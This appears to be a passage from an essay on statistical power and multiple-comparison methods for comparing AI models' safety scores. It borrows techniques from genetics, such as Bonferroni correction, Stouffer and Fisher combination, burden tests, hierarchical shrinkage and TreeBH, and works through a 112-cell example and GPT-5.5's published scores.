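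Bonferroni correction raises the cut-off to 3.51 standard errors, so chance must add 2.74 standard errors to the real gain for it to be detected. The probability of detecting the gain in any one cell falls to about 0.3%, and the developer would find 0.35 of the 112 gains on average. If the cells are independent, there is a 70% chance of finding none. Benjamini-Hochberg would rarely do better, because its cut-off is looser than Bonferroni's only when several p-values are already very small.

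After correction, the minimum detectable effect is 5.6 points, which is more than the old model's entire failure rate. A cell may even contain too few failures for any new model to show a significant gain. Suppose the old model fails on 12 of the 300 prompts and the new model fails on none. The coin-toss test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)¹², or 0.00049, just above the corrected cut-off of 0.00045. The old model must fail on at least 13 prompts before a new model with no failures can show a significant gain, and at a 5% failure rate only about 74% of cells have that many failures.

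### Splitting costs more than correcting

Rearranging the formula gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen power. The table shows how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the one-point gain, either in a single overall test or in each cell separately.

| Analysis | Cut-off | Prompts per cell | Prompts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall test | 0.05 | 35 | 3,900 |
| 112 tests, uncorrected | 0.05 | 3,900 | 439,000 |
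| 112 tests, Bonferroni | 0.00045 | 9,450 | 1,059,000 |
| 112 tests, genome-wide threshold | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 19,800 | 2,213,000 |

Splitting the overall test into 112 cells multiplies the total number of prompts needed by 112, because each cell needs as many prompts as the overall test. Correcting for multiple comparisons then multiplies that total by another 2.4. Even the genome-wide threshold, which geneticists designed for a million tests, would multiply it by only 5 instead of 2.4.

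Stricter cut-offs require relatively small increases in sample size because large chance differences are so rare. A small increase in the required number of standard errors removes most of the remaining false positives. Correcting for all 896 comparisons with four older models, instead of 112, would require only 25% more prompts per cell. *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error* gives a similar example from genetics, in which a threshold about 15 times stricter raised the number of patients needed by 17%, from 5,270 to 6,160.

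Correction is much more damaging when the developer cannot add prompts. With 300 prompts per cell, it cuts the chance of detecting a gain from 12% to 0.3%, because the test has far too few prompts even without correction. Sham and Purcell (2014), in a review of genetic studies, likewise say that testing against strict thresholds is useful only if the studies have adequate power.

The developer in the example has 33,600 prompts, which is more than eight times what the overall test needs but only about 3% of what the 112 corrected tests need. However, the overall test cannot show where a change occurred, and it is poor at detecting a large change confined to one cell. Suppose harmful answers rise by 10 percentage points in a single cell, where the models disagree on 12% of prompts, and nothing changes elsewhere. The corrected test for that cell would detect the rise about 96% of the time. The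 overall test would detect it only about 11% of the time, because the overall failure rate would rise by just 0.09 points.

### What else lowers power

#### Small subgroups

Some languages, user groups and types of attack have far fewer prompts than others. PolyRoute has 322 test messages in total but only about 26 per language. With the full set, the smallest difference Khan and K S can detect is 3.3 to 9.5 points, depending on how often two systems disagree. For a single language, it is about 12 to 34 points, so they do not rank systems by language.

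Comparisons between groups of people have the same problem, especially when the groups are uneven. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees to check whether language models could imitate human respondents. About three-quarters of the employees were women, so any comparison by sex depended on a small number of men. In the human data, 81% of the comparisons between demographic groups had too little power to detect a small difference. With groups of that size, failing to find bias in a model would be weak evidence that it had none.

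#### Related and translated prompts

Miller measured how much related questions increase the standard error on three tests with Anthropic's models. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 unrelated ones. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the standard error rose by 10%.

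The third test, MGSM, consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Grouping the translations of each problem made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 710 independent ones. A developer who combines seven translations therefore cannot count them as seven separate sets of prompts, although translation does not reduce the information in any single language's result. These ratios are for a single model's score and may be smaller for a paired difference, because some of the shared difficulty cancels out.

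Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a simple formula for the loss of information:

effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here, m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. When two models are compared, ρ is the correlation between their paired differences within a template. If a cell's 300 prompts come from 12 templates with 25 prompts each, even a low correlation of 0.1 makes them equivalent to only 88 independent prompts. The minimum detectable effect in the 112-cell example would then rise from 3.6 points to 6.7.

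#### Scores near 100%

When failures are rare, an improvement that removes a fixed share of them is harder to detect. Scores vary less, but there is also less room for improvement, and the second effect is larger. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 5% to 4%, which removes a fifth of failures, takes about 3,900 prompts. Detecting a drop from 0.5% to 0.4% would take about 39,000, assuming the two models' results differ one-tenth as often.

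Kaur calculated the power of eight sets of safety tests to detect a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 15% with 250 prompts to 59% with 2,100, and was 19% for HarmBench, which has 400. Halving a rate of 8% would be much easier to detect, and four of the eight sets had adequate power for that. The calculation uses only the number of prompts and an assumed harm rate, so it does not measure the quality of the tests. One of the eight sets tests for needless refusals and another is a multiple-choice exam about safety, so neither measures harmful answers.

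#### Grading errors

Random grading errors reduce the apparent difference between models and add noise. If the grader in the 112-cell example misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, the expected gain falls from 1 point to 0.88, and the share of prompts on which the models receive different grades rises from 5% to 8.4%. The number of prompts needed in a cell then more than doubles, from 3,900 to about 8,500. Most of the increase comes from the wrongly flagged safe answers, because safe answers are so common.

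People make such errors too. In *SafeStart* (2026), a study of whether a method for running models more cheaply weakens their refusals, two people labeled 587 responses without knowing which version of the model had produced them. Their agreement was high, at 97.3%, but the 2.7% on which they disagreed is still larger than the one-in-a-hundred gain that the 112-cell example tries to detect.

Wrong labels matter more as models improve. In PolyRoute, a second language model disagreed with the official answer to nine of the 322 messages. Those nine could explain at most nine of the weakest system's 125 errors. The best fine-tuned system made 11 errors, and two of them were on disputed messages.

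### What raises power

#### Pairing

Giving both models the same prompts is often the easiest way to improve the test. In the 112-cell example, the developer would need about 6,700 prompts per model in each cell if the two models were tested on separate prompts, instead of 3,900. The benefit can be greater when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model without pairing. If the new model fixed half of the old failures and introduced no new ones, a paired test would need about 1,560.

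This method requires developers to keep the result for each prompt. With those results, *evalci* can run a paired test. It can also estimate how many questions a planned comparison needs.

#### Repeated answers

A model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next, so averaging several answers to each prompt reduces noise. Wang finds that in paired comparisons, this randomness usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison typically needs a difference of 11 points to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

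Averaging repeated answers to each prompt cannot remove the uncertainty from testing only a sample of the possible prompts. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to less than 8. Even an unlimited number of answers would leave it at 6.6.

The same limit applies to the 112 cells. If randomness in the answers accounted for half of the variance, unlimited repetition would reduce the minimum detectable effect from 3.6 points to about 2.6. Detecting a one-point gain with 80% power on 300 prompts, even with unlimited repetition, would require that randomness to account for more than 92% of the variance.

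Developers also need to count repeated answers correctly. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 held-out prompts (1.2%) drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed example of a refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, and one of the four prompts drew such a response only about half the time. The report did not give the share of all 1,640 answers that were judged more harmful than the refusal. That share would be closer to what users experience, because they see individual answers.

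Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, because this changes the behaviour under test. It can also increase the variance between questions, which remains after averaging repeated answers to each question. At the lowest temperature, a model may always correctly answer a question it previously got right 60% of the time, and always fail one it got right 40% of the time. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature triples the minimum variance that remains after averaging.

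Even at the lowest temperature, a model can give different answers to the same request. *SafeStart* ran the original models four more times at this setting, on the same 472 harmful requests in a different order. The share of harmful responses changed by up to 2.75 percentage points between runs, because the hardware does not always perform its calculations in the same way.

#### More or harder prompts

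Adding prompts always helps if they contain new information, but with diminishing returns. Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many prompts.

Using harder prompts can reduce the number needed to detect an improvement. Suppose more persuasive requests raise the old model's failure rate from 5% to 50%, and the new model again fails one-fifth less often. If the two models also disagree ten times as often, about 385 prompts would be enough to detect the difference, instead of 3,900. But the new model's advantage may not be the same on harder prompts, and an attack that succeeds against both models almost every time reveals very little about which is safer.

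Wang warns that difficulty cannot make up for a very small sample. A single success on a famous unsolved problem would be impressive, but a test made up of such problems will usually produce only failures, and so no information. Once models start to succeed on some questions, the usual calculations apply. Wang suggests getting more information from each hard question, for example by examining how the model solved it. Safety evaluators can similarly read the full record of an attempted attack, which may show that a model came close to giving harmful help even if it refused in the end.

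### Minimum detectable effects in recent papers

Several evaluation papers from 2026 state how small a difference they could detect. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests whether AI agents that operate computers reveal private information. Its main study has 117 cases and a smaller one has 50. *SudoBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within their permissions, and calculates the smallest detectable difference separately for each cell. Its figures correspond to cells with about 45 cases. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares how readily models flatter users through an app and through a programming interface. Before collecting data, the researchers calculated how many responses they would need to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 57%.

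| Paper | Cases per comparison | Cut-off | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* | 796 | 0.05 | 7 points |
| Khan and K S, all languages | 322 | 0.01 | 3.3 to 9.5 points |
| *Capable but Careless*, main study | 117 | 0.05 | 11.7 points |
| *Capable but Careless*, smaller study | 50 | 0.05 | 17.2 points |
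| *SudoBench* | about 45 | 0.05 | 18.5 to 42.4 points |
| Khan and K S, one language | 26 | 0.01 | 12 to 34 points |

These tests can detect large differences, which is often all the researchers need. The main differences in *Capable but Careless* were far above the minimum detectable effect. The paper also divided the cases by type of failure, but these groups had only 75, 24 and 18 cases, so it described the results without testing them for significance. *SudoBench* colours its tables to show which results are at least as large as the minimum detectable effect for their cell.

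Successive frontier models often differ by much less. In seven of OpenAI's nine comparisons between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the score changed by 3.2 points or less, which is below every figure in the table. A test with few failures can detect smaller changes than one with scores near 50%, but it still needs enough prompts.

The minimum detectable effect is especially useful when a result is not significant. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how different models store the same information in memory, found a difference of 0.009 on its main measure, but with 172 cases it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. It estimates that detecting an effect of the observed size would require 10 to 15 times as many cases, and concludes that its data cannot distinguish a small effect from none.

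Statistical power also affects which findings appear in a paper. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 52 biases in language models' decisions, with effects of 1.5 to 6 points. The smallest effects came from experiments with larger samples or a less strict correction. The other experiments may have had biases of the same size but were less likely to detect them.

### Prompts are cheaper than people

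Geneticists increased their statistical power mainly by recruiting more people, eventually millions for studies of height. AI evaluators have some advantages over them. They can give two models the same prompt repeatedly without earlier attempts affecting later ones, and they can use another model to write thousands of new prompts.

Generated prompts are less useful if they are variations on a few ideas. In the earlier example, a cell had 300 prompts from 12 templates, with a correlation of 0.1, which made them equivalent to 88 independent prompts. Adding more prompts from the same templates could never raise that figure above 120. Reaching the equivalent of 3,900 independent prompts would take at least 390 templates. Writing that many may be difficult in a narrow category such as Korean requests about disordered eating.

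Human attackers can also produce many prompts that count as only one trial. Kaur gives the example of an expert who tries a hundred approaches, basing each on the model's previous response. Those attempts form a single trial because they all depend on one person's strategy. Another independent trial would require someone to start again without knowing what had worked.

Generated prompts may also be unlike anything users write. Language models wrote all of PolyRoute's messages, and Khan and K S warn against treating the results as a measure of performance on real customer messages. They kept a message only if the model that wrote it later assigned it to the intended department, which removed some ambiguous cases a real company would have to handle. Two of the messages labelled Turkish appear to be in English.

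Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this does not show that the benchmark prompts are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question, and thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the existing benchmarks.

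## Finding a small gain spread over many tests

In the 112-cell example, the new model is one percentage point better in every cell, but testing each cell separately and correcting for multiple comparisons usually finds no significant difference. An analyst can still detect the gain by combining the cells, much as polygenic scores combine genetic variants that individually miss the genome-wide significance threshold. The best method depends on whether the changes are all in the same direction and whether the analyst needs to know which cells changed.

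### One pooled difference

The simplest method ignores the cells and treats all 33,600 prompts as one test. The analyst averages the paired scores (+1, −1 or 0 for each prompt) and divides by the standard error:

z = average paired difference / √(variance of the paired scores / number of prompts) = 0.01 / √(0.0499 / 33,600) = 8.2

The z-score is the number of standard errors between the result and zero. If the models were equal, a z-score this large would occur less than once in a trillion tests. The analyst has run only one test, so no multiple-comparison correction is needed. With this many prompts, the pooled test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as 0.34 points.

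These figures assume the prompts are independent. If grouping prompts that share a template doubled the standard error, the z-score would fall to about 4.1 and the p-value would rise to about 0.00004, which is still strong evidence.

If the prompts in the seven languages are translations of the same 4,800 originals, the analyst should average the seven paired scores for each original and calculate the standard error from those 4,800 averages. In the worst case, where all translations of a prompt give the same result, the z-score is 3.1 and the p-value is about 0.002.

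A pooled test is more sensitive to such overlap than single-cell tests are. If the chance errors in any two cells have an average correlation of r, the variance of the pooled result is 1 + 111r times what it would be for independent cells. A correlation of 0.027 doubles the standard error. Nobody would notice a correlation that small by looking at a few cells, so the analyst has to work out the grouping from how the prompts were written.

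### Combining separate results

Readers of a system card rarely have the result for each prompt, but they can combine the published results for each cell.

The sign test uses only the direction of each change, so it works on a table with no sample sizes or confidence intervals. If the models were equal and the cells independent, each cell that changed would be equally likely to show a gain or a loss. In a typical run of the 112-cell example, about 83 cells would show a gain, 20 a loss and 9 a tie. The p-value for 83 gains against 20 losses is below one in a billion. The test discards information, though, because it counts a change of 0.1 points as much as a change of 20.

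Stouffer's method also uses the strength of the evidence in each cell. The analyst adds up the z-scores of k cells and divides by the standard deviation that the sum would have if the models were equal:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

The average z-score in the 112 cells is 0.775, so Z is about 112 × 0.775 / √112, or 8.2. This matches the pooled test because every cell has the same number of prompts. When cells differ in size, the analyst can give larger ones more weight.

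Fisher's method combines p-values instead:

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

If the models are equal, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom and averages 2k. The p-values should be one-sided, measuring only evidence of a gain, because two-sided p-values would also count losses towards the total. In the 112-cell example, X would average about 424 instead of 224, which is roughly as convincing as a z-score of 7.6.

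Stouffer's method is better at detecting many weak gains, and Fisher's is better at detecting a few strong ones. Suppose nine cells each have a one-sided p-value of 0.2. Stouffer's method gives a combined p-value of 0.006, while Fisher's gives 0.049. If one cell instead has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other eight have 0.5, Stouffer's gives 0.11 and Fisher's gives 0.04. Choosing between the methods after seeing the results would amount to an extra, uncorrected test.

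#### How many cells improved

A significant combined result may mean only that the new model is better on at least one test. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) separates two further questions: on how many datasets one system is better than another, and on which ones. It answers the first with partial conjunction tests, which statisticians had developed to check whether a finding holds across several studies.

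To test whether at least u of k cells differ, the analyst sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values and checks whether the rest still give evidence of a difference. If they do, the analyst concludes that at least u cells differ. The analyst starts with u = 1 and increases it until the result is no longer significant. A Bonferroni version of the test multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number remaining, while a Fisher version combines all the remaining p-values.

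The two versions give quite different results for the ten p-values used earlier to compare correction procedures. The Bonferroni version gives 9 × 0.004 = 0.036 for u = 2 and 8 × 0.009 = 0.072 for u = 3, so the analyst can be 95% confident that at least two areas differ. The Fisher version gives 0.026 for u = 6 and 0.10 for u = 7, so the analyst can be 95% confident that at least six differ. But the Fisher version doesn't show which six, and it requires independent tests. Dror and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni version when datasets may be related, as they often are in language research.

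In the 112-cell example, the Fisher version would typically show that the new model is better in at least a quarter of the cells.

### Gains in some cells and losses in others

If a new model improves on fraud and gets worse on weapons, the two changes can cancel out, and the pooled test and Stouffer's method can miss both.

Geneticists face this problem with rare variants. The effects of these variants are hard to detect one at a time, so researchers usually test all the rare variants in a gene together. Chen, Coombes and Larson (2022) describe two main types of these tests in *Recent advances and challenges of rare variant association analysis*.

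A burden test scores each person by the number of rare variants they carry in the gene, with more weight on variants that seem likely to matter. It then checks whether people with higher scores are more likely to have the disease. This works well if most of the variants shift the risk in the same direction, but the association weakens if some raise the risk and others lower it, because the score adds them together.

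A variance-component test checks whether people who carry similar sets of variants also tend to have similar traits. In its common form, this amounts to squaring the evidence for each variant before adding it up, so effects in opposite directions cannot cancel. For the cells of a system card, the two tests would be:

burden = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ)²

variance component = w₁z₁² + w₂z₂² + … + wₖzₖ²

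Here, w is the weight of each cell. With equal weights, the burden test is equivalent to a two-sided version of Stouffer's method.

The table compares the methods on the 112-cell example and on a variant in which the new model is one point better in half the cells and one point worse in the other half. It gives the typical strength of the evidence as a z-score.

| Method | Gain in every cell | Gains in half, losses in half |
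|---|---|---|
| Pooled difference | 8.2 | 0 |
| Stouffer or burden | 8.2 | 0 |
| Fisher (one-sided) | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| Sign test | 6.3 | 0 |
| Variance component | 3.9 | 3.9 |

In the mixed case, the variance-component test would detect a difference at the 0.05 cut-off about 97% of the time. The pooled test would detect one only 5% of the time, no more often than if the models were equal. But the variance-component test gives the same result in both columns, so it cannot show whether the new model is safer or more dangerous.

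Researchers who do not know which pattern to expect can combine the two tests. SKAT-O computes ρ × burden + (1 − ρ) × variance component for several values of ρ between 0 and 1, and accounts for that search in its p-value. *Progress in methods for rare variant association* explains that ρ = 1 gives the burden test and ρ = 0 the variance-component test. Chen and colleagues note that no test is the most powerful in every situation, and that geneticists often use flexible combinations such as SKAT-O in whole-genome searches.

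Including cells where nothing changed dilutes the evidence. *RAREsim2*, a paper on simulating rare genetic variants, makes the same point about variants with no effect. If only ten of the 112 cells improved by a point, the pooled z-score would be about 0.7, while pooling those ten alone would give about 2.4. However, the analyst has to choose the ten before seeing the results. Chen and colleagues give the same warning about regions of the genome, since a region picked for its excess of variants in patients may have that excess by chance.

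### Estimating all the cells together

A hierarchical model can use the overall pattern and still give an estimate for each cell. It has two levels:

observed gain in cell i = true gain in cell i + sampling error, with standard error s

true gain in cell i = average gain μ + a difference specific to the cell, with standard deviation τ

The first level describes the noise in each measurement. The second describes how much the true gains vary between cells. The analyst estimates μ and τ from all the cells, then combines each cell's own result with the average:

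estimated gain = μ + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (observed gain − μ)

The fraction in brackets is the weight on the cell's own result. When the cells are very similar (τ is small) or the measurements are noisy (s is large), the estimate moves closer to the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage or partial pooling.

Each of the 112 cells has a standard error of 1.29 points. The table shows the estimates for two cells if the average gain is one point. One cell had an observed gain of four points, and the other had an observed loss of two.

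| Spread of true gains (τ) | Weight on the cell's own result | Observed gain of 4 becomes | Observed loss of 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 0.5 | 13% | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 38% | +2.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 84% | +3.5 | −1.5 |

In the original example, every cell has a true gain of one point, so τ is zero. A perfect estimate of τ would move every cell's estimate to the average, which the developer knows to within about a quarter of a point. The developer could then conclude that all 112 cells had improved, including those with a measured loss. This conclusion depends heavily on τ being close to zero, so an analyst should account for the uncertainty about τ in each cell's interval.

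#### When shrinkage can replace correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a model of this kind often makes correction unnecessary. Bonferroni correction widens each estimate's interval without changing the estimate, whereas shrinkage moves the estimates closer together, so spurious differences are less likely to appear. Shrinkage multiplies the z-score for a comparison between two cells by 1 / √(1 + s² / τ²). With τ at 0.5 points, a z-score of 3 for the difference between two of the 112 cells would shrink to about 1.1.

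They tested this with simulations based on a study of coaching for a US college entrance exam in eight schools. The true effects of coaching varied between schools with a standard deviation of 5 points, while the standard errors of the estimates ranged from 9 to 18. Each simulation compared all 28 pairs of schools. Without correction or shrinkage, 47% of the simulations produced at least one significant difference, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With a hierarchical model, 5% of the simulations produced at least one, and 89% of the significant differences had the right sign.

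With the model, 0.5% of comparisons between schools were significant, compared with 7% with the ordinary tests. When Gelman and colleagues doubled the spread of the true effects, these figures rose to 3% and 12%, and 96% of the model's significant comparisons had the right sign. They accept that getting more reliable comparisons means making fewer claims.

The advantage is greater when each group is tested against zero and most groups moved in the same direction. Their main example is a programme for premature and underweight babies at eight sites. For the lighter babies, four of the eight Bonferroni-corrected intervals included zero. None of the hierarchical model's intervals came close to zero, because the model also used data from the other sites to estimate each site's effect.

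This reasoning requires the groups to be exchangeable, meaning that the analyst has no prior reason to expect a larger effect in one than in another. That is doubtful for a grid of policy areas and languages. For example, a developer who had just trained a model on more Hindi data would expect the Hindi cells to differ from the rest. The statistical model should then include separate terms for policy area and language, so that each cell shrinks towards the value predicted from its area and language. Gelman and colleagues do something similar with terms for sites and types of test. They also warn against treating a complicated structure, such as five outcomes for several treatments and subgroups, as one set of exchangeable groups.

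They make a partial exception for genetics, where many effects may be exactly zero and the usual error rates make more sense. Comparisons between AI models are closer to the education examples, where exact equality is rare.

#### A cell unlike the others

The standard model assumes that the true gains follow a normal distribution, which makes extreme values very unlikely. The model can therefore hide an unusually large gain, which is the kind of change a safety report most needs to show.

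Suppose 111 of 112 cells improve by one point, but harmful answers rise by ten points in the remaining cell. If the measurements match these changes on average, the fitted model estimates τ, the spread of true effects across cells, at about one point. It then shrinks the ten-point loss to about 1.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. A Bonferroni-corrected test of that cell would almost always detect the loss. An analyst looking for isolated losses should therefore keep the unshrunk results or use a distribution that allows for a few extreme cells.

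*False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) offers a more flexible version called adaptive shrinkage. It takes an estimate and a standard error for each test, and assumes only that the distribution of true effects has a single peak. It builds this distribution from a mixture of narrow and wide curves, weighted to fit the data. In the example, most cells would fit a narrow curve and the ten-point loss a wide one, so the method would pull the ordinary cells together but barely move the extreme one.

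By default, the software puts the peak at zero. This suits a genetic study in which most variants have almost no effect, but not a model that has improved slightly on every test. If every true gain were one point, the simplest version would shrink the average estimate to about 0.4 points. The software can instead estimate where the peak is, and a developer who expects a general improvement should use that option.

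Stephens also proposes reporting the local false sign rate, the probability that an effect is zero or has the opposite sign to the one claimed. If a cell has a 95% probability of a loss, a 3% probability of no change and a 2% probability of a gain, the rate is 5%. In a safety report, it is more useful to know how likely the claimed direction is to be wrong than whether two models are exactly equal.

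The assumption that the distribution of true effects has a single peak may not matter much. In *A practical guide to methods controlling false discoveries in computational biology*, the false discovery rate rose only slightly when the distribution had more than one peak. Stephens considers the assumption of independent tests harder to relax, and shared prompts and graders are likely to violate it.

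#### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has released software for this kind of analysis. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, model the number of correct answers directly, instead of assuming that scores are normally distributed. In their simplest example, each subject area (domain) has its own success rate, and those rates come from a shared distribution:

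correct answers in domain j ~ Binomial(number of questions in j, pⱼ)

log-odds of pⱼ ~ Normal(average across domains, spread between domains)

The log-odds of a success rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Using this scale keeps estimated rates between 0% and 100%. The same structure can include further levels for benchmarks, questions and repeated attempts. Luettgau and colleagues say the results need no correction for multiple comparisons because one model estimates all the quantities together. That claim depends on the same conditions as Gelman and colleagues' argument.

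The first example shows how much an average can depend on the analyst's choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Counting every question equally gives an overall score of about 78%, which mostly reflects reasoning. The hierarchical model gives about 66%, midway between the two domains. Both figures are correct, but the first describes an average question in the dataset and the second describes an average of the two domains.

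A hierarchical analysis also starts with assumptions, called priors, about how much domains differ. In this example, the prior for the spread has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, but the two domains differ by about 1.8. The data easily override this prior when there are thousands of questions, but with 20 per cell it would pull the estimates for very different cells together. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what results a prior implies before using it, and argue that an openly stated assumption can at least be criticized.

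They also suggest treating two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe for a safety report because a very short test gives a wide interval, which could easily contain the other model's.

A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared four ways of calculating uncertainty. Methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates that could make AI models appear to differ when they did not. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of questions. AI evaluations still rarely use hierarchical models.

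The US standards institute NIST examined similar models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It reported that well-specified models gave similar scores to simpler methods and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently. These models require more assumptions, but an evaluator can check some of those against the data, which may also reveal problems with the benchmark.

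#### Learning the pattern while controlling false discoveries

An analyst can learn from all the tests together without trusting the statistical model that describes them. *BONuS* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021; since expanded) applies one such method to both genetics and language models. The method suits problems where each test has several measurements, such as one variant's association with eight traits, or one AI model's performance in five languages.

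The analyst first simulates results with no true effect and mixes them in with the real ones. The analyst then fits a statistical model to find a common pattern in the mixture, and ranks all the results by how well they match it. The number of simulated results above a cut-off provides an estimate of how many real results are there by chance. The analyst tightens the cut-off until the estimated share of false discoveries is low enough. A poor model makes real effects harder to detect, but the false discovery rate stays under control because the model is fitted without information about which of the results still above the cut-off are simulated.

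At a false discovery rate of 10%, the method found 277 variants associated with a group of traits linked to heart disease and diabetes, compared with 217 for a standard test followed by Benjamini-Hochberg. Li and colleagues also analysed 1,669,057 head-to-head comparisons between 128 language models, and their method again found more models whose performance varied between languages than the standard approach. The method gains power only when effects share a pattern, so it would not help much if every model had its own unrelated strengths.

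### Testing from the whole to the cell

A developer who finds an overall improvement will usually want to know where it occurred. Stepwise testing, which resembles the gatekeeping plans used in clinical trials, can help locate it. The analyst tests policy areas only if the overall test detects a change, and tests individual languages only in the policy areas where a change is detected.

Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Testing hypotheses on a tree*, provide a procedure called TreeBH that controls false discoveries at every level. At each step, the analyst applies Benjamini-Hochberg separately to each group of tests whose parent was significant. The permitted false discovery rate for a group depends on how selective the earlier steps were:

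rate for a group = target rate × the share of tests that passed at each earlier level, multiplied together

Suppose the overall test is significant and so are 4 of the 16 policy areas. With a target of 5%, the seven languages in each of those four areas are tested at a rate of 5% × 1/1 × 4/16, or 1.25%. The stricter rate compensates for having picked the most promising areas. If all 16 areas had been significant, there would be no selection to compensate for, and the languages would be tested at the full 5%.

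In the 112-cell example, the overall test would almost always be significant. Each policy area has 2,100 prompts, which gives an average z-score of about 2.05, and Benjamini-Hochberg would typically flag about six of the 16 areas as improved. The final step would identify few cells, if any, because each has only 300 prompts. The developer could report a general improvement and name several improved areas, which is much more than a corrected search of the cells would reveal.

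The test used for each area affects which gains the procedure can detect. Bogomolov and colleagues focus on Simes's method, which sorts the k p-values in a group from smallest to largest, multiplies each by k divided by its rank, and takes the smallest result. With this method and the same target rate at every level, any area that passes will contain at least one significant language. A pooled test is better at detecting gains spread thinly over all seven languages, but an area can pass it without any single language being significant.

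A pooled test at the top can also stop the search too early. It would usually miss a ten-point rise in harmful answers confined to one cell, so the developer would never test that cell separately. Stepwise testing with pooled results is therefore best for locating a general improvement. A search for isolated dangers should start with the cells, or use a test such as Simes's at every level.

Bogomolov and colleagues prove that TreeBH controls false discoveries for certain kinds of dependence between tests and offer a stricter version that works for any kind.

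### Did GPT-5.5 get worse overall?

The simplest of these tests need only the nine pairs of scores that OpenAI published for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Six scores fell and three rose, with an average change of −1.8 percentage points. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of six or more falling would have been 130/512, so the one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.25.

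A t-test across the categories also uses the size of the changes. The changes have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so the standard error of the average change is 3.7 / √9, or 1.24 points. The average change is 1.46 standard errors below zero, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.18. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 1.1.

Neither test establishes a decline or shows that the models are equal. The interval includes a loss more than twice the observed average. With nine categories, the sign test would have given a one-sided p-value below 0.05 only if at least eight scores had fallen.

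The t-test treats the nine categories as a sample from a wider range of possible categories and estimates uncertainty from the variation between them. A test of whether GPT-5.5 did worse on prompts like those in these nine categories would instead depend on the number of prompts, which OpenAI did not publish. The table shows approximate two-sided p-values for the average change, assuming that every category has the same number of independent prompts. They are based on Wang's rule for estimating the variance of a paired difference from the models' scores.

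| Prompts per category | p-value, all nine categories | p-value without the hate category |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 400 | 0.00002 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | less than 0.0000001 | 0.00007 |

The decline could easily be due to chance if each category had 40 prompts, but with 400 per category it would be clear that GPT-5.5 scored lower on average. OpenAI's earlier claim of a significant improvement on non-violent illicit behaviour suggests that this category had hundreds of prompts, but the others may have had far fewer.

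The last column leaves out the hate category because OpenAI traced its lower score to requests for permitted translations. Without it, five of eight scores fell, and the average change shrinks from −1.8 to −1.1 points. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.36, and the t-test gives about 0.37. With 100 prompts per category, the result of the test on prompts would no longer be significant. Regrading the translation requests for both models would be better than dropping the whole category.

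Most of the average decline comes from hate and extremism, which each fell by 7.5 points. The other seven categories changed by an average of only −0.2 points, so "a general decline" describes the table poorly. The unexplained fall in extremism deserves more attention than the average decline.

### What an average leaves out

The average change in the GPT-5.5 table also depends on how much weight each category gets. The average of −1.8 points weights all nine equally. If harassment supplied half of the prompts and the analyst pooled by prompt, its 3.2-point rise would make the average a gain of about 0.4 points. An analyst could instead weight categories by how often users make such requests, or by how much harm a bad answer could do. Each weighting measures something different, so a developer should choose one before seeing the scores and publish enough detail for readers to try others.

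Weighting by frequency is particularly risky when the rarest requests are the most dangerous, because a serious loss there would barely change the average.

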